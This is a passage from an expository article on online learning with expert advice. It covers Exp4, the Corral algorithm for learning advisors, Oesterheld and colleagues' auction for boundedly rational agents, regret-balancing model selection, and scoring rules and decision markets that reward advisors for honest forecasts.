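Their proof also shows the limits of what one action can reveal. They divide the actions into K/2 pairs and give each pair its own group of about 2N/K advisors, who only ever recommend one of those two actions. In each round, one action in every pair is right and the other is wrong. All the advisors are guessing, except one who is right slightly more than half the time. Trying either action in a pair tests that pair's whole group at once but reveals nothing about the other groups. The learner therefore has to test the groups one at a time, and if the good advisor's edge is small enough, the rounds run out before the learner can identify that advisor.

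A bound with a better order of growth does not always give a better guarantee in practice. With 3 actions, 100 advisors and 10,000 rounds, the version of the improved bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues state with explicit constants is about 1,340, weaker than Exp4's 526. Another of their results, which may matter more to someone with many similar advisors, replaces the number of actions with a measure of disagreement. When each advisor names a single action, this measure is the number of different actions named, minus one. A round in which all the advisors agree adds nothing to the main term, because the learner would take the same action whichever advisor it followed. If the advisors agreed in nine rounds out of ten, this term would shrink to about a third.

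### Advisors who are still learning

Exp4's guarantee compares the learner with what each advisor recommended. That standard makes sense if the learner's actions don't affect the recommendations, but many advisors learn from results. Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2021), in *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms*, describe a mortgage broker who must send each application to a single bank, whose learning algorithm picks one of its mortgage products. A bank that receives few applications gets little feedback and may keep making poor offers. The broker then has good reason to avoid it, although it might have become the best bank with more practice. The broker's regret can still be low, because it is measured against the offers each bank made with however little training the broker gave it.

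Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, call this starvation. They set the learner the harder goal of doing almost as well as the best advisor would have done if the learner had followed it from the start. They prove that no learner can achieve this for every set of advisors.

Their counterexample can be told with two banks that each have two products. One bank's products have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, and the other's have losses of 0.3 and 0.4. The broker does not know which bank is which, and neither bank knows which of its own products is better. Each bank offers one product in the first round. From then on, it keeps that product if it saw a loss of 0.1 or 0.3, and switches permanently to its other product if it saw 0.2 or 0.4. If it saw no result, it picks a product at random in every later round.

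A bank that received every application would make at most one mistake, which would add 0.1 to its loss. But the broker can send the first application to only one bank, and in at least one of the two possible worlds it has at least a 50% chance of picking the worse one. If it does, the better bank misses its only chance to learn and picks at random from then on, so its average loss is 0.15 instead of 0.1. The broker can't do better by switching banks, because the other bank's losses are at least 0.3. The broker's expected regret therefore keeps growing by at least about 0.025 per round, which comes to 250 over 10,000 rounds.

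These banks are odd because they learn from the first application or not at all. Simple advisors can also slow learning in less contrived cases. Slivkins cites a result for three advisors with at most three internal states each, in which the average regret over T rounds shrinks no faster than 1/(log T)<sup>3/2</sup>. At that rate, going from 10,000 rounds to a million would not quite halve the average regret.

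### Corral and the stability condition

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the impossibility by requiring more of the advisors. In each round, the learner reports a loss to every advisor. If it followed that advisor, which it does with probability p, it reports the actual loss divided by p. Otherwise, it reports zero. These reports are correct on average, for the same reason that Exp4's loss estimates are, but they are noisy if p is small.

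An advisor is *stable* if this noise harms it only to a limited degree. Let R be the bound on the advisor's regret when the learner always follows it, and let ρ be the largest value that 1/p reaches. The advisor is stable if, for some α between 0 and 1, its regret under the noisy feedback is at most R times the expected value of ρ<sup>α</sup>. If α = 1/2 and the learner's probability of following the advisor never falls below 1/100, the advisor's regret is at most 10R. The paper shows that many standard learning algorithms are stable, some after small changes. Exp4 is stable with α = 1/2. The banks in the counterexample are not stable, because a bank that misses its first result never recovers.

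Stable advisors are not enough if the learner weights them as Exp4 does, because exponential weights can make p tiny and therefore ρ<sup>α</sup> huge. Earlier researchers had the learner follow a random advisor in some rounds, but this raised regret from order √T to order T<sup>2/3</sup>. For T = 10,000, that is an increase from 100 to 464, ignoring constants.

Agarwal and colleagues' own rule, Corral, lowers the probabilities much more gently. It updates each advisor's probability by

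1/p<sub>new</sub> = 1/p<sub>old</sub> + λ(charge − c),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two advisors start level, and one falls so far behind that λ times the difference between their total charges is 10. With exponential weights the learner would follow the weaker advisor about once in 22,000 rounds. With Corral's update it does so about once in 11. For an advisor with α = 1/2, the bound on its regret grows 148-fold in one case and 3.3-fold in the other.

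Corral also lets a neglected advisor recover quickly. Each time an advisor's probability falls below a new threshold, the learner raises the learning rate it uses for that advisor, by about 11% when T = 10,000. If the advisor later does well, its probability climbs faster than it would have at the old rate. The proof uses these increases to offset the harm that neglect does to the advisor's learning. A low probability means that other advisors have been doing better, so the learner is ahead of the neglected advisor's actual results. With a suitable λ, that lead is large enough to cover the harm.

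With N advisors, the resulting regret is of order √(NT) + N × R, up to logarithmic factors. Because this grows with N itself rather than its logarithm, Corral suits a handful of advisors but not hundreds. The learner also has to choose λ to fit the R of the advisor it is meant to match, and a value that suits an advisor that learns quickly may not suit one that learns slowly. In one of the paper's examples, the λ that preserves a regret of order √T for one advisor lets the regret for another rise from order T<sup>2/3</sup> to T<sup>3/4</sup>.

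Steadier rewards help, but the advisors must still meet certain conditions. Arora and colleagues assume that each action's average reward stays fixed and that only one advisor has access to the best action. Regret can then grow as slowly as a power of log T if each advisor performs well throughout, not only by the end. Without that condition, regret can reach order √T even if every advisor would have had far lower regret running alone. One of their rules runs about 2 log T copies of each advisor and judges it by the median copy, because a single copy may have an unlucky start and never get another chance. For 10,000 rounds that means 19 copies, so the rule is practical for software advisors but not for an advisor such as a bank, which can't be copied.

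Starvation is much easier to prevent when advisors can learn from rounds in which the learner did not follow them. In *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2025), the learner follows one advisor per round but can train several. It trains those whose loss might be lowest, given the uncertainty, and follows the one among them with the best guaranteed performance. This gives an untrained advisor practice before the learner relies on it. As in a silent trial, the outcome must show how every trained advisor would have done. The paper also suggests using the method in recommendation services that run several models in the background, but this works only if a user's response to the item on the screen reveals how the user would have responded to the other models' recommendations.

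### What low regret does not rule out

A regret of 526 over 10,000 rounds could mean that the learner did slightly worse than the best advisor in every round, or that it matched that advisor in 9,474 rounds and failed disastrously in the other 526. The same bound covers both cases. Exp4 also takes every recommended action with some probability. If an advisor with a thousandth of the weight is the only one to recommend a lethal dose, the patient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it. Theorists disagree about whether a learner should randomise at all.

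The guarantee also assumes that the choice in one round doesn't affect the losses in later rounds. Suppose a bad choice in the first round bankrupts the milk seller, so that every action has a loss of 1 from then on. All the advisors do equally badly in every later round, so the seller's regret is at most 1.

Exp4 makes no use of promises either. In the small example, ten tests were enough to show that advisor A, who promised a success rate of 0.9, was exaggerating. A learner using Exp4 could follow A for a thousand rounds without noticing this, because none of the five steps compares a result with the advisor's promise. An advisor who promises 0.9 starts with the same weight as one who promises 0.3, and if both deliver 0.4, the learner has no reason to prefer the one whose promise was more accurate.

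## Holding advisors to what they promise

A learner that keeps a record for each advisor can make use of advisors' promises. Oesterheld and colleagues built a theory of rational choice on such records. Standard theories assume that a rational agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so an agent offered a bet on a remote digit of π would work out the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a standard of rationality for learners with too little computing power to do that. Their learner listens to many advisors, each a program it has enough computing power to run, and tests them to find out which keep their promises.

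In every round, each advisor recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The learner picks an option and states its own estimate of the reward. It *rejects* an advisor in any round in which the advisor's promise is higher than this estimate. The learner is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. If e<sub>t</sub> is its estimate and r<sub>t</sub> its reward in round t, the average of e<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t</sub> over the first T rounds is at most zero in the limit as T grows.
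2. It covers every advisor. Either it rejects the advisor only finitely often, or the advisor's record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the learner rejects it.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A learner that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and a learner that always estimates 1 never rejects anyone. Meeting both is much harder. Suppose an advisor promises 0.6 in every round and delivers it in every test. Its record never falls, so the learner can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the learner's estimate is at least 0.6, and by the first condition its average reward must be at least 0.6 too. The learner need not follow this advisor, as long as it does equally well some other way.

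The same reasoning applies to the bet on π. In each round the learner can take a known payoff x or a payoff equal to some remote binary digit of π. One advisor always recommends the known payoff and promises exactly x, so its record stays at zero. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the learner can't predict the digits, tests of this advisor yield 0.5 on average, so its record rises. The learner can't keep rejecting either advisor, so it must eventually earn, on average, at least the larger of x and 0.49. Advisors who promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise the 0.49 in this bound toward 0.5. In the long run the learner treats the digit as a coin toss, even though the digit is fixed.

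Promises also correct for differences in difficulty between the rounds in which advisors are tested. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a learner who picks one of several numbers in each round and receives it as a reward. One advisor always recommends the largest number. A rival recommends the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the learner compares average rewards and happens to test the better advisor mostly when all the numbers are low, it will prefer the rival. Random testing would prevent this, and so do promises, because the better advisor can promise little in poor rounds and a lot in good ones, so that its record is zero in both.

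### An auction among the advisors

Oesterheld and colleagues meet both conditions with an auction in a virtual currency. Every advisor starts with no wealth. Round n then has four steps:

1. Each advisor bids its promise or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The learner follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
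4. Every advisor receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n i²) for the i-th advisor on the list.

With only a few advisors, the learner can give each of them 1/n. Suppose the milk seller does this with three advisors. In round 10 the allowance is 0.1, and the winning recommendation brings a reward of 0.7.

| Advisor | Recommends | Promise | Wealth before | Bid | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
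| 1 | Tea | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Yoghurt | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | Bread | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Advisor 1 promises the most but has too little wealth to back its promise, so the seller stocks yoghurt. Advisor 2 delivered 0.1 more than it bid and has enough wealth to win again.

Each advisor's total allowance must grow without limit, or a good advisor who failed its first few tests might never be tested again. But the allowance also covers promises that no advisor has earned, so the average amount handed out per round must shrink to zero. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … meets both requirements because it grows forever, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The factor 1/i² keeps each round's total finite even when the list of advisors is endless.

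The proof that the learner does not overestimate tracks the advisors' total wealth. The winner pays the learner's estimate and receives the reward, so total wealth equals all allowances plus all rewards minus all estimates. No advisor can bid more than it has, so total wealth is never negative, and the estimates exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance. With an allowance of 1/(n i²), the excess after a million rounds is at most 23.7, or about 0.00002 per round.

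To prove coverage, suppose the learner keeps rejecting some advisor. The learner's estimate is the highest bid, so an advisor who promises more than the estimate must have bid less than it promised. That happens only when its wealth is below its promise, and so below 1. But its wealth is at least its total allowance plus its record, since it never pays more than it promised. Its record is therefore lower than 1 minus its total allowance, and falls without limit as the allowance grows. The learner must also keep testing the advisor, because an advisor who stopped winning would save its allowance until it could bid its full promise, and then the learner could no longer reject it.

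Running the auction takes little computation beyond running the advisors, but the learner must be at least slightly slower than the advisors it covers. Otherwise, an advisor could simulate the learner, recommend an option the learner was not going to take, and promise 1. The learner would then reject this advisor every time without ever testing it.

### What a false promise can buy

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the learner eventually succeeds, but they don't say how much it loses before then. The two calculations below apply the auction's rules to simple cases and are not from their paper.

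Suppose there are 100 advisors and each receives an allowance of 1/n in round n, which adds up to about 14.4 over a million rounds. One advisor promises 0.6 and always delivers it. The other 99 promise 0.9 and deliver nothing, so a learner who always followed the highest promise would earn nothing. From the second round on, the honest advisor can afford its bid, and it never loses wealth, so an overclaimer has to pay at least 0.6 to win. An overclaimer has no income except its allowance, so it can pay for at most about 14.4/0.6 = 24 tests. All 99 together win at most about 2,400 of the million rounds, and the learner loses about a quarter of one percent of what the honest advisor would have earned.

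The tests also become rarer. Each overclaimer must accumulate 0.6 from a shrinking allowance before its next test, so the round number of each test is about 1.8 times that of the previous one. After a test in round one million, the next comes about 800,000 rounds later.

An advisor can also acquire wealth by promising too little. Suppose a new advisor delivers 0.9 but promises only 0.61, just enough to outbid the honest advisor. Over 100 rounds it receives 90 and pays 61, which leaves it with 29. If it then starts giving worthless advice at the same price, its savings last another 47 rounds.

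The learner still earned more overall than it would have with the honest advisor, 90 over those 147 rounds instead of 88.2. In general, an advisor can waste only its allowance plus whatever it earlier delivered beyond its bids. This limit protects the learner's total but not any particular round. An advisor that plans the switch, as in economists' models of exploited trust, can choose which rounds to spoil.

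Competition reduces these savings. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Oesterheld compared the auction to a market in which profit margins disappear. If another advisor makes the same good recommendations and promises 0.9, an advisor who bids 0.61 never wins. When rewards are predictable and there are enough advisors, the winner barely breaks even. When rewards are uncertain, an honest advisor can lose its wealth through bad luck, so promising slightly less than it expects to deliver is safer.

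The auction also lets an advisor specialise. Oesterheld told Filan that an advisor can bid on one kind of decision that comes up every 10,000 rounds and bid zero the rest of the time. A learner that judges each advisor by its total over all rounds, as Exp4 does, has no such way to use an advisor only where it is good.

### When the reward depends on the learner

Regret compares the reward the learner received with the reward it would have received from an option it didn't test. The auction never uses this comparison, and the difference matters when the reward depends on how the learner chooses.

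Oesterheld and colleagues' main example is the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other, the bait, pays 1 if the learner's program chooses the sure option when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its own program would know which option it was going to take. If it knew it would take the sure option, the bait would be worth 1, and it would take the bait instead. If it knew it would take the bait, the bait would be worth 0, and it would take the sure option instead. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

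One advisor recommends the sure option, promises 0.5 and always delivers it. A learner who meets the two conditions must therefore eventually earn 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking the sure option in nearly every round. An advisor who recommends the bait and promises 1 delivers nothing in each test, so its record falls by 1 every time.

Regret counts the bait as a missed opportunity. A learner that always takes the sure option earns 0.5 per round, but its regret is also 0.5 per round because the bait was worth 1 in every round. A learner that doesn't randomise can reduce its regret to 0.25 per round at best. It does this by taking the bait half the time, which cuts its average reward from 0.5 to 0.25.

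Randomising solves the problem as long as the offer cannot depend on the outcome of the learner's draw. Suppose the learner tosses a coin, and a separate run of its program, with its own coin toss, determines what the bait is worth. Then both options are worth 0.5 on average, so the learner has an average reward of 0.5 and no regret. Exp4 relies on this kind of randomness.

Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this. Their counterexample is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted the choice and set the payoffs accordingly. The learner chooses between two boxes and takes the left one with probability p. The left box contains 1/4 + p/2, and the right box contains p/4 more than the left.

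| Probability of taking the left box | In the left box | In the right box | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average reward is 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 and the regret is p²/4. Both rise with p, so the learner with the least regret also has the lowest reward. If both boxes always contained 1/4 + p/2, every learner would have zero regret, even though a learner who always went left would earn three times as much as one who always went right.

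A defender of regret can reply that, in practice, artificial agents can almost always randomise independently. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine and the exact content of any random input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. Oesterheld and colleagues concede most of this but still object on philosophical grounds. They think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the situation, and that it would be odd for the theory to depend on such predictions being rare.

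The defender can also measure regret as Agarwal and colleagues did, against what the best advisor would have earned if the learner had followed it from the start. By that standard, an advisor who always recommends the left box would have earned 0.75, and a learner who always takes the right box has a regret of 0.5. Low regret then goes with high reward again in the example, but the learner cannot observe what it would have earned under a different history.

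For many decisions the dispute makes no difference. For example, yoghurt sells equally well whatever probability the milk seller gave to stocking it. The dispute matters when other agents predict the learner, which Oesterheld described to Filan as the core of game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Regret-minimising learners end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two learners that meet their conditions can settle on cooperation, but not that they usually will. In the experiments Oesterheld mentioned to Filan, which used fairly simple advisors, the learners generally defected. Philosophers also disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, so the example will not persuade everyone.

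### Slow and short-sighted

The auction's guarantees hold only in the limit, and a good advisor can wait a very long time for its first test. Suppose the i-th advisor on the list receives an allowance of 1/(n i²) in round n, and an honest advisor already delivers 0.6. An advisor in fifth place who would deliver 0.9 every time needs about 1.8 million rounds to save enough for its first test. In tenth place, it needs about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Larger allowances shorten the wait, but the learner then spends more time on bad advisors. Oesterheld told Filan that the speed of learning depends on balancing early funding for the right advisor against overly generous funding for everyone else.

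The learner must also keep testing advisors with terrible records, because any of them might just have been unlucky. This is acceptable when a bad test wastes only one round, but not when it leads into a trap the learner cannot escape.

The criterion is also myopic. If a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers the reward of the next 1,000 rounds, the learner should still learn to take it under this criterion. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that one might extend the auction by giving each winner the later rewards as they arrive, at a discount. An advisor with a multi-step plan would then risk another advisor winning the auction halfway through and ruining the plan.

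Letting advisors buy several steps at once leads to other problems. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a comment on an internet forum, considers an advisor that has bought the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. If the advisor never has to sell, a rich one can keep control for so long that no competitor gets a chance. If it must sell to anyone who offers more than it paid, competitors can buy the plans that turn out well and leave it with the rest.

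In the comment's example, an action earns 15 if a coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, an average of 10. A sensible advisor would pay up to 10 for it. After the toss, but before the reward arrives, a second advisor offers slightly more than 10 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The first advisor then collects about 10 for heads or 5 for tails, an average of 7.5, so bidding more than that would lose money on average. An alternative action worth 8 would win the auction, although it is worse. The proposed remedy is to let advisors make bids that depend on the coin, but they would then have to track many details irrelevant to the original decision.

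### Claims about regret

Advisors that are learning algorithms need a different kind of promise. A new bank algorithm may make poor offers at first and good ones later, so a promise of high reward from the start would be false. Its developer may instead be able to prove a limit on its regret after a given amount of practice. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) presents a rule for choosing among advisors that make such promises, some of which may be false. Unlike the auction, the rule has guarantees for any finite number of rounds.

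Advisor i claims that its regret after n tests is at most R<sub>i</sub>(n). The learner follows whichever remaining advisor has the lowest claimed regret so far, which keeps the claims nearly equal. This method, called *regret balancing*, comes from earlier work by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. If all the claims were true, the learner's total regret would be at most about M times the lowest claim, where M is the number of advisors. Balancing is useful because some claims may be false, and it limits how much the learner relies on any of them before checking. A learner who knew that all the claims were true could simply follow the advisor with the lowest one.

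The check, called a *misspecification test*, compares two limits on the best average reward that anyone could achieve. If advisor i's claim is true, the best possible average is at most i's average reward plus its claimed regret per test. It is also at least the average reward of any other advisor j, since nobody can beat the best. Each limit needs a margin for chance, m, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The learner removes advisor i if

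i's average reward + R<sub>i</sub>(n<sub>i</sub>)/n<sub>i</sub> + m<sub>i</sub> < j's average reward − m<sub>j</sub>

for some j. Advisor i's claim must then be false, unless an unusual run of luck has exceeded the margins.

Suppose one advisor claims a regret of at most √n after n tests, and a more modest one claims at most 4√n. The two limits are equal when the bold advisor has had 16 times as many tests. After 1,700 rounds, the bold advisor has had 1,600 tests and the modest one 100, so both limits are 40. Suppose the bold advisor has averaged 0.5, with a margin of error of 0.05, and the modest one has averaged 0.8, with a margin of 0.20. If the bold advisor's claim were true, the best possible average would be at most 0.5 + 40/1,600 + 0.05 = 0.575. But the modest advisor's results show that the best possible average is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The learner therefore removes the bold advisor,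 after losing about 480 units of reward by following it.

A bold claim therefore buys many tests, as a high promise does in the auction, but the guarantee limits the damage. Suppose the claims have the form d<sub>i</sub>√n, at least one is true, and B of the M are false. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret after T rounds is at most of order

(M + d√B) × d√T,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d belongs to any advisor whose claim is true. A learner who knew from the start that this claim was true could keep its regret to d√T, so M + d√B is the price of not knowing. Gross exaggerators add little to the regret in the long run. If a false claimant's regret in fact grows in proportion to its tests, the learner removes it early, and its contribution to the total hardly grows with T.

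The guarantee has two weak points. It does not apply if every claim is false. A true claim can also be too loose, because proofs often overstate an algorithm's regret by a large constant factor. If an advisor's regret is √n but its developer can prove only a bound of 10√n, the advisor gets a hundredth of the tests it would get with an accurate claim.

### Ignoring the claims

Both problems disappear if the learner estimates each advisor's regret from its results. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2024) gives two rules for this. Under both, the learner keeps an estimated coefficient d for each advisor and follows the advisor with the lowest d√n. The *doubling* rule starts every advisor at the same low coefficient and uses the misspecification test. When an advisor fails, the learner doubles its coefficient instead of removing the advisor,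 so it tests that advisor less often but can still return to it. The *direct* rule calculates the coefficient from the gap between the advisor's average reward and the best average so far.

The regret of both rules is at most of order dM√T + d²√(MT), again ignoring logarithms. This resembles the earlier guarantee, but d now describes the best advisor's regret in this run, not a bound provable in advance. The difference is large for algorithms that depend on luck. An algorithm that explores too little may find the best option at once or get stuck on a poor one, like the myopic learners who gave up on a good advisor after a few failures. A learner with several such advisors can stay with one that got lucky and have lower expected regret than any of them alone.

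Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile compared the rules in simulations, repeating each simulation 100 times. They gave the fixed-claims rule several copies of each advisor with different claims, because no accurate claims were available. UCB is the optimistic rule based on confidence intervals. The figures are average total regret.

| The learner chooses among | Doubling | Direct | Fixed claims | Corral | UCB |
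|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one algorithm | 431 | 560 | 6,452 | 5,498 | 574 |
| Versions that explore more or less | 1,608 | 1,413 | 3,452 | 2,807 | 918 |
| Versions that use more or fewer features of each case | 2,347 | 2,365 | 6,258 | 5,294 | 5,718 |

In the first row, the differences among doubling, direct and UCB are within the margin of error. UCB was clearly best in the second row but did poorly in the third, while the two data-driven rules did reasonably well in all three. The comparison puts the fixed-claims rule at a disadvantage, because the extra copies gave it many more advisors to test. It might have done much better with one accurate claim per advisor, but a learner usually doesn't have accurate claims.

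Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, tested the doubling rule on four Atari video games. The advisors were three neural networks with different designs, and following an advisor meant letting it play one game and learn from the result. The learner came to perform about as well as the best network trained alone. The best network received 58% of the games in Pong but only 41% to 46% in the other three, where weaker networks got most of the practice. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best network received 41% and the second-best 40%.

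The paper states as a theorem that each advisor's share of the tests is exactly proportional to 1/d², so an advisor with twice the regret coefficient gets a quarter as many tests. But the proof starts from values that agree only to within a factor of three, so the relation is approximate at best.

In Afshar and Pacchiano's second experiment, the advisors were five agents learning to control simulated robots. They differed in step size, which sets how strongly each update changes the network. The doubling and direct rules outperformed the fixed-claims rule, Corral, UCB and EXP3 (the version of Exp4 without advice). UCB led early on but settled on a step size that was best only at the start, and then stopped improving. Both experiments used three random starting points per condition, which is few for algorithms whose results vary so much between runs.

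That variation can also help. If each copy of an algorithm fails with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that four copies all fail is less than 1%. Afshar and Pacchiano prove that the doubling rule can exploit this, though doing so spreads the tests over more copies.

The factor d² in the guarantee is expensive when even the best advisor learns slowly, and a lower bound that Marinov and Zimmert proved in 2021 shows that it is unavoidable in the worst case. Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, reduce it to d by averaging over the situations a learner might face. Their learner begins with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible set of rewards is, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every test. In each round it does three things:

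1. It draws one set of rewards at random from its current belief.
2. It calculates how much regret each advisor's past choices would have had if those rewards were the true ones.
3. It follows the advisor with the lowest total.

An advisor that has been tested only a few times has had little chance to accumulate regret, so it gets its turn without any bonus or allowance. The learner uses every advisor's tests to update the same belief, so if one advisor's recommendation to stock yoghurt fails, the learner also thinks less of every other advisor whose advice to stock yoghurt it has followed before.

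Afshar and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order dM√T + √(MT), ignoring logarithms. The lower bound still holds, because this expectation averages over the prior and a learner can still do worse in an unlikely situation. In one simulation, the learner chose among six versions of UCB, which explored to different degrees, and did about as well as the best of them.

The guarantee depends on a correct prior, which again the learner may be unable to check. In a simulation with two actions, Afshar and colleagues gave the learner a prior that favoured the wrong action. The learner recovered when one of its four advisors had the correct prior, but it was no longer competitive when all the advisors had wrong priors too.

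## Paying or weighting advisors so that they report honestly

In the virtual-currency auction, an advisor that delivers 0.9 can bid 0.61 and save the difference, so what it promises may differ from what it believes. A rule is *incentive-compatible* if an advisor does best by reporting its true belief. The learner must announce such a rule before the advisors report and then keep to it.

The basic tool is a *scoring rule*, which pays an advisor according to its forecast and what then happens. It is *proper* if no other report pays more on average than the true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report pays less. One strictly proper rule pays 1 minus the squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An advisor who believes that success has probability b and reports r expects

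1 − b(1 − b) − (r − b)²,

which is highest at r = b. Absolute error doesn't have this property. An advisor with a belief of 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.6 − 0.2r, so it does best to report certainty.

### When the forecast decides what gets tested

Scoring by squared error encourages honest weather forecasts because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. It can reward dishonest forecasts when the learner acts on them. Suppose an advisor believes that action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. The learner takes the action with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, as one minus its squared error. If the advisor is honest, the learner takes A and the advisor expects a score of 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the advisor reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the learner takes B and the advisor expects a score of 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

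Lying about A doesn't lower the advisor's score, because the learner never sees how A would have done. The advisor scores higher when the outcome is more predictable, and B is more predictable because it nearly always fails. The learner's chance of success drops from 0.6 to 0.1.

Rewarding improvements on earlier forecasts does not solve the problem. Hanson suggested in 1999 that organisations could use *decision markets*, in which people forecast the result of each possible action and only the forecasts for the action taken are scored. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If this forecaster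 corrects only the solar figure, the company chooses wind and the forecaster earns nothing, because the wind forecast has not changed. If the forecaster also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar figure.

### Taking every action sometimes

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem, and Chen and colleagues worked out when the learner can avoid it. The learner must give every action a positive probability and divide the score by the probability of the action it took. Exp4 applies the same correction to losses.

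Suppose the learner takes the action with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and divides the advisor's score by the probability of the action taken. An honest advisor's expected total score is 0.9 × 0.76/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.91/0.1 = 1.67. If the advisor instead reports 0.05 for A, the learner will usually take B, but the probabilities still cancel. The advisor's expected score for A drops from 0.76 to 0.46, which lowers its total to 1.37.

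The advisor doesn't need to know the probabilities. It only has to trust that the learner might take any of the actions, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets*.

To keep the advisors honest, the learner must sometimes take an action it has good reason to think is bad. In the example, this lowers its average success rate from 0.6 to 0.55. It could reduce the loss to 0.0005 per round by taking B only once in 1,000 rounds, but it would then owe the advisor up to 1,000 for a single forecast whenever it took B. Once it has heard the forecasts, the learner would also prefer to take A for certain, and if the advisors expect it to do so, they have a reason to lie again.

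Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated advisors who learned by trial and error which reports paid best. Each advisor saw a few balls from two urns, and the learner had to pick an urn of the right type. When the learner randomised its choice, the advisors soon learned to report accurately. When it always picked the urn the reports favoured, they learned to manipulate the learner, though its decisions were often still surprisingly good.

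### Choosing the best action for certain

A learner who does not randomise can ask for less information. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the learner always takes the action with the best forecast. Squared error is symmetric because it treats success and failure alike, so an accurate forecast earns as good a score for an action that nearly always fails as for one that nearly always succeeds.

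An asymmetric rule can reward the advisor for finding a good action. The advisor recommends one action and states its success probability r. The learner takes that action, then pays the advisor 2r − r² if it succeeds and charges the advisor r² if it fails. This is equivalent to selling the advisor 2r shares for r² in total, with each share paying 1 if the action succeeds. An advisor who believes the action succeeds with probability p expects to earn p² − (r − p)², which is highest when r = p. Since an honest report earns p² in expectation, the advisor also wants to recommend the action with the highest p. In the example, it expects to earn 0.36 by recommending A and 0.01 by recommending B.

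Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's *decision scoring rules*, the advisor reports only the best action and its value, so the learner gets no reliable forecast for the other actions. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (2022) links these rules to schemes that pay experts in proportion to what the decision maker earns. Paying several advisors who disagree is harder, and Wang and Pfeiffer call it an open question in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023).

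Their own solution is to score forecasts of something the learner will see whichever action it takes. A company choosing between two product lines might have a confidential market test of one of them. It asks the advisors to forecast the test result for each product, scores the forecast for the product it tested, and then launches whichever product looks better.

Suppose the test is positive for two-thirds of products that would succeed and one-third of those that would fail. An advisor who gives product A a 0.6 chance of success should forecast a positive test with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.53. The company can convert a test forecast s back into a success probability as 3s − 1. Lying about A now lowers the advisor's expected score if A was the product tested, even if the company launches B. But the incentive is weaker than with a direct forecast. Understating A's chance of success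 by 0.3 changes the test forecast by only 0.1, so the penalty is a ninth as large.

A learner without such a signal can pay one advisor for its signal with a share of the reward, or compare two advisors' signals over many similar tasks. Either way, the advisors who supply the signal must not collude with those who forecast it.

### Advisors who want to be followed

Many advisors care more about influence than about being paid for a forecast. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) mentions pollsters, whom the website FiveThirtyEight rated publicly and weighted in its election forecasts. The paper models advisors who forecast a series of events and want the learner to follow them as often as possible. It starts with *myopic* advisors, who care only about their weight in the next round.

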